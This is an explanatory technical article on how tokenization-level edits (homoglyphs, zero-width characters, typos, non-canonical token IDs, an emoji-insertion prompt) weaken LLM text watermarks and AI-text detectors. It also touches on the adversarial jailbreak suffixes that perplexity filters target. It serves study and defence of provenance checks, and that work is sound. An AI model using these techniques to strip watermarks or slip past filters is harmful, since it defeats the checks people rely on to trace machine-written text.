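# Tokenization-level attacks on text watermarks, perplexity filters and AI-text detectors

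## How tokenizers, watermarks and perplexity scores work

A tokenization-level attack changes how a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, divides a text while leaving it nearly the same for a human reader. A token is often a word or part of one, and a language model handles each token as a single unit with its own number, the token ID. For example, a small teaching tokenizer, described below, reads the word "hug" as one token. If someone puts a zero-width space (a Unicode character that takes up no visible room) between the "u" and the "g", the word looks the same on the screen, but the tokenizer returns four tokens: "h", "u", a marker for an unknown character, and "g".

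Watermark detectors, perplexity filters and AI-text detectors all compute their scores from tokens, so changing the tokens changes the input to the score, even if no reader would notice. A watermark detector tests for a statistical signal that a model's provider deliberately put into the text. A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, without relying on a watermark.

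### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to split up text. BPE began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation software, whose networks typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle any others. With BPE, the vocabulary consists of frequent fragments. In their toy example, the word "lower" does not appear in the training data, but the system can still split it into "low" and "er".

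Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* demonstrates the procedure on a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). Training starts from single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The first merge joins "u" and "g", which occur together 20 times, into "ug". The second joins "u" and "n" (16 times) into "un", and the third joins "h" and "ug" (15 times) into "hug". The example stops there, but a real tokenizer continues for tens of thousands of merges.

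To tokenize new text, the program splits it into letters and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them. The word "hug" goes from "h", "u", "g" to "h", "ug" and then to "hug", while "bug" stops at "b", "ug" because no rule joins those two. When the zero-width space separates the "u" from the "g", the rule for "ug" no longer applies. The rule for "hug" fails too, since it needs "ug". Because merges build on earlier merges, one character in the middle of a word can prevent the whole token from forming.

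The damage a given character does depends on the tokenizer. The toy tokenizer has an unknown-character marker because its base vocabulary holds only seven letters. GPT-2's tokenizer, and many later ones, start from the 256 possible bytes instead, so no character is unknown. A zero-width space takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers. They found that some of these tokenizers keep the bytes of such characters, some have dedicated tokens for them, and some delete them before merging starts, so that inserting them has no effect.

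Most tokenizers also split text at spaces first and never merge across those splits. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a word between two spaces therefore always gets the same tokens, whatever surrounds it. An edit inside one word normally doesn't change the tokens of other words.

### One string, many tokenizations

BPE is deterministic, so its standard procedure gives each string exactly one token sequence, the canonical tokenization. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, define this with two functions. The encoder τ turns text into tokens and the decoder κ turns tokens back into text. A token sequence s is canonical if it survives the round trip:

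τ(κ(s)) = s

Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same string is non-canonical. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the canonical form of "the" is the single token 1169, but the sequences 83, 258 ("t", "he") and 400, 68 ("th", "e") also spell it. BPE follows its merge order rather than searching for the longest match, so the canonical form can differ from what a person would guess. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in the vocabulary.

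The number of possible tokenizations grows very fast with the length of the string. With the toy vocabulary, "hug" can be tokenized in three ways: as "hug", as "h", "ug", or as "h", "u", "g". The string "hughug" therefore has nine tokenizations, and k copies of "hug" have 3^k. Ten copies are only thirty letters long but have 59,049 tokenizations, one of them canonical. In ordinary prose too, every word that can be tokenized in more than one way multiplies the total. A string of n characters has at most 2^(n−1) tokenizations, because each of the n−1 gaps between characters is either a cut or not, and it reaches that maximum only if the vocabulary contains every possible piece. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of tokenizations under the tokenizer that Vieira and colleagues used.

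Training data contains only canonical sequences, but a model's final step gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, including tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical. Models therefore sometimes generate non-canonical sequences.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that much of the later work either extends or attacks. At each step a language model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token. The watermark interferes between the logits and the draw:

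1. A hash function turns the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. With a secret key in the hash, outsiders cannot reproduce the number.
2. That number seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

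Suppose γ is 0.5 and δ is 2. If the green tokens together had half of the probability, the bias multiplies their odds by e², about 7.4, and raises their share to 88%. The bias does very little where the next word is almost certain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" nearly always follows. If "Obama" is red and had a probability of 99%, it still has about 93% after the bias. This protects the quality of the text, but it leaves hardly any watermark signal in predictable passages such as code, quotations and stock phrases.

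The detector does not need the language model. It needs the key, the tokenizer and the text. It tokenizes the text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it, and counts how many tokens are green. Call that count G and the number of scored tokens T. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about γT times, with a variance of γ(1−γ)T, so the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

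With 100 tokens and γ = 0.5, an ordinary text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5. If the detector counts 75, then z = (75 − 50) / 5 = 5. Chance alone produces a score that high about three times in ten million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. At that threshold, a 100-token text is flagged if it has more than 70 green tokens.

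The z-score depends heavily on text length. If three quarters of the tokens are green, z equals half the square root of T, so a 64-token text scores exactly 4 and a 400-token text scores 10. The watermark's designers tested 200-token texts from the model OPT-1.3B, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The average text had 159.5 green tokens, for a z of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts at the threshold of 4. The texts it missed were mainly predictable ones. The calculation also treats the positions as independent, which is wrong when a phrase repeats, because the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. To correct for this, the designers prefer to count each repeated pair only once.

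A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), describes the scheme by four settings: the hash function, γ, δ and the context width h, which is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. The original version uses h = 1, so the detector scores each token and also uses it to find the next token's green list. With h = 4, each token helps determine the green lists at the next four positions, so altering one token can disturb more of the score. Unigram, a variant with h = 0, uses one fixed green list for the whole text.

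This test uses token IDs, which are specific to one tokenizer. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared six tokenizers. The word "watermark", with a space before it, is one token for Qwen2.5, two for Pythia and three for TinyLlama, and none of the IDs match. A detector with the right key but the wrong tokenizer therefore checks the wrong lists.

### SynthID-Text and sampling-based watermarks

Other schemes leave the logits unchanged and embed the watermark when sampling each token. The best known is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* describes its three components as a seed generator, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function. The seed comes from the key and may also depend on the preceding text. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the sampling step: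 the system draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, uses the key to compute a pseudorandom score for each, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate. SynthID-Text runs this selection as a tournament with several rounds.

A single round with two candidates shows where the signal comes from. If each token's keyed score is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the candidates are different tokens, at least one of them scores 1 three-quarters of the time, and that one wins. Ordinary text would score 1 only half the time. The detector recomputes the scores from the text and the key, adds them up, and checks whether the total is higher than expected for ordinary text. When both candidates are the same token, the round doesn't raise the expected score, so this design is also weaker on predictable text. The detector must also recover the same tokens and seeds that the generator used, so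 it depends on the tokenizer just as the green list does.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time.

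A text of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in four, has a perplexity of 4. If an edit breaks one of them into three fragments, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the text has twelve tokens and its perplexity rises to about 16. Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, explain the effect of look-alike characters by noting that the altered words split into more tokens and that these tokens have lower probabilities. The increase in perplexity comes from the low probabilities. Because perplexity is averaged over all tokens, extra fragments that are easy to predict lower it. For example, once the first byte of a rare character has appeared, the remaining bytes may be close to certain. An odd character will usually raise perplexity, but the size of the increase depends on the tokenizer and the scoring model.

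A perplexity filter flags text with high perplexity. Its main target is the adversarial suffix, an often nonsensical string added to a prompt to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. AI-text detectors treat low perplexity as a warning sign instead, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The same character edit can therefore make a filter more likely to flag a prompt and a detector less likely to flag an essay.

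### Two families of AI-text detector

Likelihood detectors compute a score from the probabilities that a language model gives to a text's tokens, and compare it with a threshold. Raw perplexity is a crude score because some subjects are more predictable than others, and the better-known tools correct for this. DetectGPT makes slightly altered copies of the text and checks how far the log-probability falls, on the assumption that it falls further for machine-written text. Fast-DetectGPT needs only a single pass, in which it compares each token's probability with that of the alternatives at the same position. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity under one model by an estimate of how surprising such a text should be, computed from the predictions of two models.

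Trained classifiers use no such formula. Their developers train a neural network on labeled examples to distinguish human from machine-written text. OpenAI's 2019 detector and the ArguGPT project's detector are both trained classifiers built on RoBERTa, a network designed to analyze text rather than generate it. Classifiers also receive tokens, but nobody can calculate by hand how a strange token will change the result, as one roughly can with perplexity, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The families also overlap. Ghostbuster, for example, is a trained classifier whose inputs are token probabilities from weaker language models.

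### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode gives every character a code number, and UTF-8 stores that number as one to four bytes. Homoglyphs are characters that have different numbers but look the same, such as Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" on most screens. The Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter takes two, and a tokenizer's merge rules for the Latin letter do not apply to the Cyrillic one. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes lists of characters that people commonly confuse.

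Zero-width characters, by contrast, add to the string without replacing anything. They have legitimate uses, so the presence of an invisible character does not prove that anyone has tampered with a text. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of watermarks made from homoglyphs and invisible characters, notes that Khmer uses the zero-width space to mark word breaks, and that 22 of the 40 languages in the study already use some of the characters that such a watermark would insert.

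### Measuring a detector with AUC

Experiments in this field often report a detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive text (such as a watermarked one) above a random negative one. Zhang and colleagues compute it from the true and false positive rates at every threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, positives tend to score lower than negatives. Li (2026), in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, gives ties half credit.

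Suppose three watermarked texts have z-scores of 5, 3 and 1, and two ordinary texts have 2 and 0. The watermarked text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. With a threshold of z > 4, however, the detector would catch only one of the three watermarked texts. AUC measures ranking, so a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most watermarked texts at the strict threshold that a real deployment would need. Many experiments therefore also include the removal rate, which is the share of watermarked texts that the detector no longer flags after editing.

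### Three situations in which tokens change

Work on tokenization and detectors covers three easily confused situations, which differ in whether the text changes and who supplies the tokens.

**(a) The text is unedited but tokenizes differently when a program reads it back.** Suppose a model using GPT-2's vocabulary writes "Thing" as "Th" and "ing". The published page contains only the letters, so a detector has to tokenize them again. It gets "T" and "hing", and looks up the colours of two tokens that the model never chose. Converting tokens to text and back is called retokenization. *Look It Up* (2026) notes that it can also change the number of tokens. This is serious for the watermark in that paper, where each token carries one bit of a message, because one extra token shifts every bit after it. A green-list count is less affected, since the two token sequences usually match again within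 a word or so. Such mismatches affect a small share of tokens, but a long text is more likely to contain one.

**(b) Someone edits the text, and the new string gets a new canonical tokenization.** The zero-width space in "hug" is one example. Zhang and colleagues show that replacing one "t" in "letter" with a look-alike can split the word into "le", the foreign character and "ter". Ordinary typos also change the tokenization. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is a single token, but leaving out the "p" produces "de", "vel" and "oment". Typos in that study split words into two to five tokens. All of these sequences are canonical, because the tokenizer has correctly applied its rules to the edited string. The person making the change needs only a text editor. The edit damages a watermark by introducing tokens that the generator never chose, which lead to the wrong green lists for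 the tokens after them.

**(c) The text stays the same, but someone supplies non-canonical token IDs.** A user passes 83 and 258 straight to the model instead of typing "the" and letting the tokenizer return 1169. This requires bypassing the tokenizer, which anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can do. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models still handle most tasks given such input, so this is a workable way to present a familiar request as an unfamiliar token sequence.

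Replacing the usual token IDs with an unusual sequence that decodes to the same text does not affect a detector that receives only text. If s is the unusual sequence, the detector receives the string κ(s) and computes τ(κ(s)), the same canonical tokens it would have found if nobody had changed the IDs, so its score is identical. A filter could detect the difference only if it received the token IDs.

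## How often retokenization changes text that nobody has edited

A language model can write "nobody" as two tokens, " no" and "body", but retokenizing the text produces the single token " nobody". Yan and Murawaki (2025) use this example in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* to introduce tokenization inconsistency, their name for any such mismatch in unedited text.

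### Few tokens, many texts

Yan and Murawaki tested Llama-2-7b on English, Swallow-7b on Japanese and Qwen2.5-7b on Chinese. Each model continued the opening words or characters of web texts, producing 1,000 texts at each of five lengths. The researchers converted each text to a string, tokenized it again and compared the new tokens with the original ones.

The token-level rate is the share of all tokens, generated and retokenized, that have no exact counterpart on the other side. It stayed between 0.16% and 0.56% and did not rise steadily with length. The text-level rate, which is the share of texts with at least one mismatch, rose steeply:

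| Model | 25 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (English) | 3.9% | 17.7% | 33.6% | 53.0% |
| Swallow (Japanese) | 3.9% | 9.6% | 15.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (Chinese) | 8.7% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 66.4% |

The two rates are consistent. Llama-2's token-level rate at 200 tokens was 0.228%. If each token independently had that chance of a mismatch, 1 − (1 − 0.00228)^200, or about 37%, of 200-token texts would contain at least one. The measured 33.6% is slightly lower, as expected if mismatched tokens come in groups, like " no" and "body".

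### Why many mismatches vanish

A program can also run this comparison after every new token during generation, but many of the mismatches it finds disappear by the end of the text. Of the tokens that caused a mismatch when they first appeared, 82% in Swallow and 88% in Qwen2.5 caused none in the finished text, compared with only 9% in Llama-2.

Most of the temporary mismatches come from characters that the model has only partly generated. A Japanese or Chinese character usually takes three bytes in UTF-8, and a model may need more than one token to produce one. After the first of those tokens, the text ends in an incomplete character, so tokenizing it again gives different tokens. Once the model generates the remaining bytes, the tokens match. In Qwen2.5, 60% of the mismatches disappeared after one more token and another 28% after two.

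The "nobody" mismatch does not repair itself in this way. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) proved that under BPE a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow it. No merge crosses the boundary between two final tokens, so BPE makes the same merges to the left of that boundary as it would if the text ended there. Every beginning of a canonical sequence must therefore be canonical too. The proof also holds for tokenizers that first split the text into words, with some exceptions for whitespace and English contractions.

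Llama-2's mismatches persist mainly because the model fairly often produces special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The decoder leaves these out of the string, so the receiver cannot recover them. The 33.6% figure includes such cases and therefore overstates how often mismatches affect ordinary English words.

### Other models and languages

Dong and Qin (2026) found much lower rates in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, which studies training systems that may receive a model's text instead of its token IDs. They sampled 2,048 answers per setting from four models, on three-digit addition and school-level math word problems, and excluded answers that ended inside a character or spelled out a special token. Qwen2.5-0.5B had mismatches in 4.1% of its answers to the word problems, and in 5.2% when the prompts used a chat format. The rate was below 0.4%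 in every other setting, including all those with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. At most 0.08% of tokens differed in any setting.

These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because arithmetic answers are more uniform than continuations of web pages. But they suggest that "a third of texts" is not a general figure for language models. Dong and Qin also sorted the 274 mismatched stretches by type. In 201 of them, retokenization merged tokens that the model had produced separately, as with "nobody". Another 65 only moved a boundary, for example from "H" and "AVING" to "HAV" and "ING", which leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The remaining 8 split a token. The type of mismatch matters a great deal for watermarks that count positions.

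The rate depends heavily on language. When Chatzi and colleagues asked models to rephrase short Wikipedia texts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave non-canonical output in 0.2% of cases in English and 10.3% in Swahili. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 0.7% and 18.0%. They also found that commercial GPT and Claude models produced identical text with different tokenizations. In longer translations into German, once a GPT model had tokenized a word non-canonically, it usually did so again when the word reappeared. Mismatches are therefore not fully independent, and a text that repeats an unusual name could contain many.

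### The rollback method

Because mismatches are rare and often temporary, Yan and Murawaki designed a correction for watermarking that waits before it acts. It works during generation:

1. After each new token, the program decodes everything written so far, tokenizes the result and compares the two sequences.
2. If they differ, it lets the model write up to q more tokens and keeps checking.
3. If the sequences match again within that period, the program does nothing.
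4. If they still differ at the end, it deletes the token that caused the mismatch and the q tokens after it. The model then draws again at that point, with the offending token excluded.

In the "nobody" example with q = 2, the program would let the model write two more tokens after "body", then delete all three because the mismatch remained. The model would then have to continue from " no" with a token other than "body". The researchers set q to 2 for Llama-2, where waiting rarely resolves a mismatch, and to 10 for the other two models, where most mismatches resolve within two tokens. The method increased generation time by 1% to 5%.

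They tested it on four watermarks, with 500 texts of 200 tokens for each scheme and model. Three are green-list schemes: LeftHash, which is the original version, SelfHash, which has a wider context, and Unigram. The fourth, Gumbel, is a sampling-based scheme. For the three green-list schemes, watermark strength is the z-score. Gumbel's strength is on a different scale and not comparable with the others. These are the results for unedited Llama-2 texts:

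| Scheme | Context width | Strength without rollback | Strength with rollback | AUC without rollback | AUC with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftHash | 1 | 7.58 | 7.73 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SelfHash | 4 | 7.33 | 7.44 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Unigram | 0 | 7.76 | 7.77 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Gumbel | 5 | 21.43 | 23.60 | 0.952 | 0.956 |

Average strength rose for every scheme on all three models, but by no more than 0.15 for the green-list schemes. No AUC changed by more than 0.005, and some fell.

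The gains are small because a mismatch barely lowers a green-list detector's z-score. A LeftHash text with a z-score of 7.58 has about 77% green tokens. If " no" and "body" become " nobody", the detector loses the signal from those two tokens and from the next one, whose green list now depends on the wrong predecessor. Three tokens at 77% contribute about 0.8 more green tokens than expected by chance. The standard deviation for 200 tokens is about 7, so losing those three lowers the z-score by roughly 0.1, and most texts have no mismatch. Some of the measured gain is probably chance variation between two sets of 500 texts. The 10% gain for Gumbel is especially hard to explain by mismatches in 0.2% of tokens, even though each can disturb the next five positions.

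### Hidden messages that cannot be read

Some other schemes fail after a single mismatch anywhere in the text. In steganography based on language models, for example, a sender hides a message in the choice of tokens. At each step, the sender and receiver run the same model to get the same list of candidates, and the sender's choice encodes a few bits. Each list depends on the exact tokens that came before, so after one wrong token the two lists differ and the rest of the message may be unreadable.

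When Yan and Murawaki embedded a random 128-bit message without correction, extraction failed for about 10% of Llama-2 texts, 5% of Swallow texts and 7% of Qwen2.5 texts. The failure rate was highest when the sender could choose from only four candidates per step. In that setting, Llama-2 texts carried 1.11 bits per token, so a message needed about 115 tokens, and 20% of extractions failed. That failure rate is close to the 17.7% of 100-token texts that had a mismatch in the first experiment.

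Yan and Murawaki check every candidate before encoding any bits and remove those that would not survive retokenization. The receiver can apply the same filter, so both sides work from the same list and extraction is always correct as long as nobody changes the text. Rollback is not suitable here because the receiver could not tell which tokens the sender had tried and discarded.

### A signature that fails on intact text

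*Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a watermark of the same name that is meant to reveal whether anyone has altered a text. The program hashes the first tokens and signs the hash with a secret key. It then writes the signature into the following tokens, one bit per token. At each position, it chooses the highest-ranked candidate whose hash equals the next bit of the signature. Anyone with the public key can read the bits back and check the signature against the first tokens.

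A digital signature verifies only if every bit is correct. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that one inserted or deleted token makes verification fail, so they added a second, statistical signal, which can still trace the text to its model when the signature does not verify.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, measured how often Bileve signatures survive retokenization in unedited text. They ran the official Bileve code on Llama-3.2-1B to produce 500 texts, each with a 44-token message and 512 tokens to carry the signature. The signature verified on 8.9% of the texts after retokenization, and on 100% when they checked the stored token IDs instead. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival scheme, but the second check leaves little doubt that retokenization caused the failures.

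A small chance of a mismatch at each token could explain this result. If all 556 tokens have to survive, a 0.43% chance per token would lower the success rate to about 9%. That mismatch rate is within the range that Yan and Murawaki measured. Bileve may also produce more mismatches than ordinary generation, because it often has to pass over the most natural token to find one with the right hash. In the same tests, its texts had a perplexity of 62, compared with 10 for Feng and colleagues' scheme.

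### One extra token shifts every later bit

Multi-bit watermarks carry an identifier, such as a user number, instead of only marking a text as machine-written. *Look It Up* encodes a 24-bit identifier as a 127-bit codeword, and each of the first 127 tokens carries one bit. The extractor reads the bits and searches a secret codebook for the closest entry. The extra bits allow it to correct errors. Any two codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the right one is still the closest after up to 17 wrong bits.

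This protection works only if every bit is in its place. If the twentieth and twenty-first tokens merge, the extractor can still read most of the later bits correctly, since each depends only on a token and its predecessor, but they all appear one position too early. About half of the remaining 106 bits will then differ by chance from the bits at the same positions in the true codeword. That makes about 53 errors, and the code can reliably correct only 17. A variant that uses BCH, a standard error-correcting code, can correct 21, so it also fails. The recommended version of the scheme compares codewords by edit distance, which counts a missing bit as one deletion, so a shift affects it only marginally.

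The paper's correction prevents the shift during generation. After drawing a token, the program decodes the whole sequence, encodes it again and checks that the number of tokens is the same. If it isn't, the program rules that token out and draws another from the same probabilities, until one passes or it reaches a retry limit. Checking the length is enough because a boundary that only moves, as in "HAVING", may flip a bit or two but leaves the later bits in place. The check needs no extra run of the model and takes 0.70 milliseconds per token, about 1.2% of the generation time. With this check, the version that compares bits position by position recovered the full 24-bit identifier from 99.9% of unedited 200-token texts by Llama-2. That rate would be very unlikely if a third of the texts still had mismatches that changed their length.

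Unlike rollback, this check rejects a token immediately. This does little harm on the paper's English prompts, but in Japanese or Chinese, where more than 80% of mismatches are temporary, the check could reject many harmless tokens that contain only the first part of a character.

Other designs try to make position matter less. *Synchronization-Free Algebraic Fingerprints for Large Language Models* (2026) ties each bit to a pair of tokens, so recovery depends on how many pairs survive, not where they are. *RMCW* (2026) tests short windows of text for the structure of the code and adds up the evidence, without trying to recover the whole codeword. *CORE-BREW* (2026) tries a limited number of shifted alignments, which its limitations section calls only a partial answer to insertions and deletions.

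### Baseline error and deliberate edits

An experiment on attacks needs a scheme's error rate on unedited text as a baseline. Suppose 95% of Bileve signatures fail after the texts are edited. Because 91% fail without any edits, the edits would account for only about four percentage points. For a green-list watermark, the baseline error is close to zero, so nearly all of a large drop in detection after editing is due to the edits.

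A scheme with only a few accidental mismatches in unedited text is not necessarily robust to editing, because an editor can make as many changes as the text allows and choose where to put them. Checking tokens during generation also cannot prevent later changes to the text. The steganography paper *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) makes this criticism of existing corrections, including Yan and Murawaki's, which assumes that nobody alters the hidden message.

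Editing can have a much larger effect than retokenization alone. When Yan and Murawaki gave each token of the Llama-2 texts a 40% chance of being replaced, LeftHash's average z-score fell from 7.58 to 2.57 and its AUC from 0.996 to 0.878. With rollback, the figures for the edited texts were 2.58 and 0.879. In *Look It Up*, inserting random words amounting to 10% of the tokens reduced the share of correctly recovered identifiers from nearly 100% to just under 60%, even with the length check and edit distance.

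## What one character edit does to a watermark score

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described character edits in the 2023 paper that introduced the green-list watermark. They expected text normalization, which converts variant characters and spacing to a standard form before tokenizing, to deal with most of these edits.

### The attacks named in 2023

Kirchenbauer and colleagues list attacks that make small changes to the text, such as adding extra spaces, misspelling words or inserting zero-width characters. Changing the spacing, for example by replacing a line break with a space, can also change how the tokenizer splits the next word, although most words in an ordinary sentence are not vulnerable to this. Look-alike characters have a larger effect. "Lighthouse" is normally two tokens, but it becomes nine if Cyrillic look-alikes replace the "i" and the "s".

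For all of these except misspellings, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed normalizing the text. The detector should ignore whitespace when it computes the hash, convert look-alikes to standard letters and delete zero-width characters. They warned that simple look-alike replacements could otherwise break enough tokens to remove the watermark, but thought that surface changes should not be a serious threat to a detector that normalizes. They had no technical remedy for misspellings, but noted that misspelling many words would badly damage the text. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), who introduced Unigram in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, considered Unicode substitution "rather satisfactorily addressed" and concentrated on other attacks. Zhang and colleagues later defeated normalization by combining several kinds of edit.

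Another attack on the 2023 list leaves no unusual characters in the finished text, so normalization can't counter it. The user asks the model to write an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. During generation, each word's green list depended on the emoji before it. In the published text, a different token comes before the word, so the detector checks the wrong list almost everywhere. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered such prompts the strongest attacks that they knew of, though the prompts require a capable model and use extra tokens. The researchers suggested training models to refuse these requests. Zhao and colleagues point out that the attack fails against Unigram, which uses a single green list regardless of the preceding token.

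### The attack range of an edit

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also estimated how much editing a watermark can survive, but they counted whole tokens. Their example is a 1,000-token text under a strict version of the scheme, in which the model never writes a red token. An editor who knows the rule and changes 200 tokens can turn 400 red, because each change can affect both the changed token and the one after it. The other 600 stay green, which gives a z of about 6.3. An editor who doesn't know the rule turns only about 200 tokens red, since each affected token still has an even chance of being green, and z is then about 19.

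This calculation keeps the text at 1,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that a character edit often splits one token into several and so affects more of them. They call the number of tokens an edit affects its attack range. With a context width of h, replacing one token affects that token and changes the green lists of the next h tokens, so the range is h+1. A look-alike character in the middle of a word typically produces at least three new tokens, as in "letter", and the next h tokens also get different green lists, so the range is h+3. For h = 1, the edit affects four tokens instead of two.

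They illustrate this with a text of four tokens, each with a watermark score of 1. Replacing one token leaves two of the four intact, so the average score falls by half. Inserting a look-alike character leaves two intact tokens out of six, so the average falls by two-thirds.

Both edits leave the same two original tokens intact. The wider range comes entirely from the two extra tokens, which dilute the average but remove no signal that a token replacement would have kept. Li draws this distinction formally for a watermark scored on bytes, by counting the scoring positions an edit removes separately from those it creates. Only the removed positions can reduce the number of green units.

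### A worked example

The earlier example text has 100 tokens, 75 of them green, and a z-score of 5 at γ = 0.5. An editor who does not know the key alters ten tokens, spaced far enough apart that the effects do not overlap. With h = 1, each edit affects two scored positions, the altered token and the one after it. That leaves 80 positions unaffected, with about 60 green tokens.

If the editor replaces whole tokens, about half of the 20 ruined positions will be green by chance. The detector then counts 60 + 10 = 70 green tokens out of 100:

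z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4.0

If the editor instead uses look-alikes that split each altered token into three, the text grows to 120 tokens. The 80 untouched positions still contain about 60 green tokens. The other 40 positions, four for each edit, contain about 20 by chance. The detector counts 80 green tokens out of 120:

z = (80 − 60) / √30 ≈ 3.65

Lost signal lowers z from 5 to 4 in both cases, and dilution lowers it by another 0.35 when the tokens split. In that case, the number of green tokens rises from 75 to 80, but the number expected by chance rises from 50 to 60 because the text has more tokens.

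More generally, let p be the share of green tokens in the original text, and let k separate edits each turn one token into m pieces. Putting the expected number of green tokens into the usual formula gives

z = (p − γ)(T − k(h+1)) / √(γ(1−γ)(T + k(m−1)))

The numerator is the surviving signal, and it does not depend on m. The number of pieces only affects the denominator, which measures the random variation in a text of the new length. With ten edits, the results are:

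| Pieces per altered token | Tokens in the text | Expected green tokens | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole-token replacement) | 100 | 70 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 110 | 75 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 130 | 85 | 3.51 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, a typo, deletion or insertion usually splits a word into at least two tokens, swapping letters usually produces two to four, and a look-alike character often produces three or more. In their conference slides, one look-alike splits "language" into four tokens.

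Although the attack range of a look-alike is twice as wide here, z is only 9% lower than after a whole-token replacement. That difference can still determine whether the detector flags a text near the threshold. If each untouched token independently has a 75% chance of being green, a detector with a threshold of 4 would flag about 85% of the unedited texts, 46% after ten token replacements and 38% after ten look-alikes. Zhang and colleagues measured a gap in the same direction, but its size differed a good deal between their two models.

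A detector that could recognize and skip the ruined positions would find 60 green tokens among 80 after either kind of edit, for a z of 4.47. Real detectors cannot do this, and an analysis that assumes they can makes a watermark look much stronger than it is. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a simplified version of SynthID-Text's tournament with h = 4 and 4,000 scored tokens. With 95% detection and 1% false positives required, the detector could tolerate the replacement of 20% of the tokens, compared with 36% if it knew which positions had survived.

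### What the example assumes

Creo and Pudasaini expect the new tokens created by look-alike characters to be green with probability γ, here one half. They expect the same of the unchanged token that follows, because the detector now checks it against a different list.

Zhang and colleagues' four-token illustration assumes instead that every affected position scores zero. Under that assumption, token replacement would leave the 100-token text with 60 green tokens out of 100, for a z of 2.0. Look-alikes would leave it with 60 out of 120, for a z of 0, which is the average for unwatermarked text. An editor who knows the key can approach the token-replacement result by choosing red replacements that also make the next token red. The look-alike result is less realistic, because someone who inserts a look-alike has little control over the colours of all the pieces.

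The chance of one half is also an average over possible keys. Under Unigram, a token always has the same colour, so if an editor uses the same look-alike ten times, its token is green every time or red every time. In the example, this would move z up or down by about 0.9. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of the detector that counts each distinct token only once, which largely removes this effect.

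**The example assumes that edits do not overlap.** Randomly placed edits sometimes fall next to each other and ruin the same position twice, so they ruin fewer positions in total. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability d, a position survives only if its own token and all h context tokens are untouched, which has probability (1 − d)^(h+1). For h = 1, this is 81% at d = 10%, close to the 80% in the example. At d = 40% it is 36%, compared with 20% if the edits never overlapped. Delbianco and colleagues tested this formula in simulations with h = 1, 2 and 4 and replacement rates up to 45%, and the results differed from it by at most 0.01. The formula covers replacements that leave the number of tokens unchanged, so it includes the lost signal but not the dilution from split tokens.

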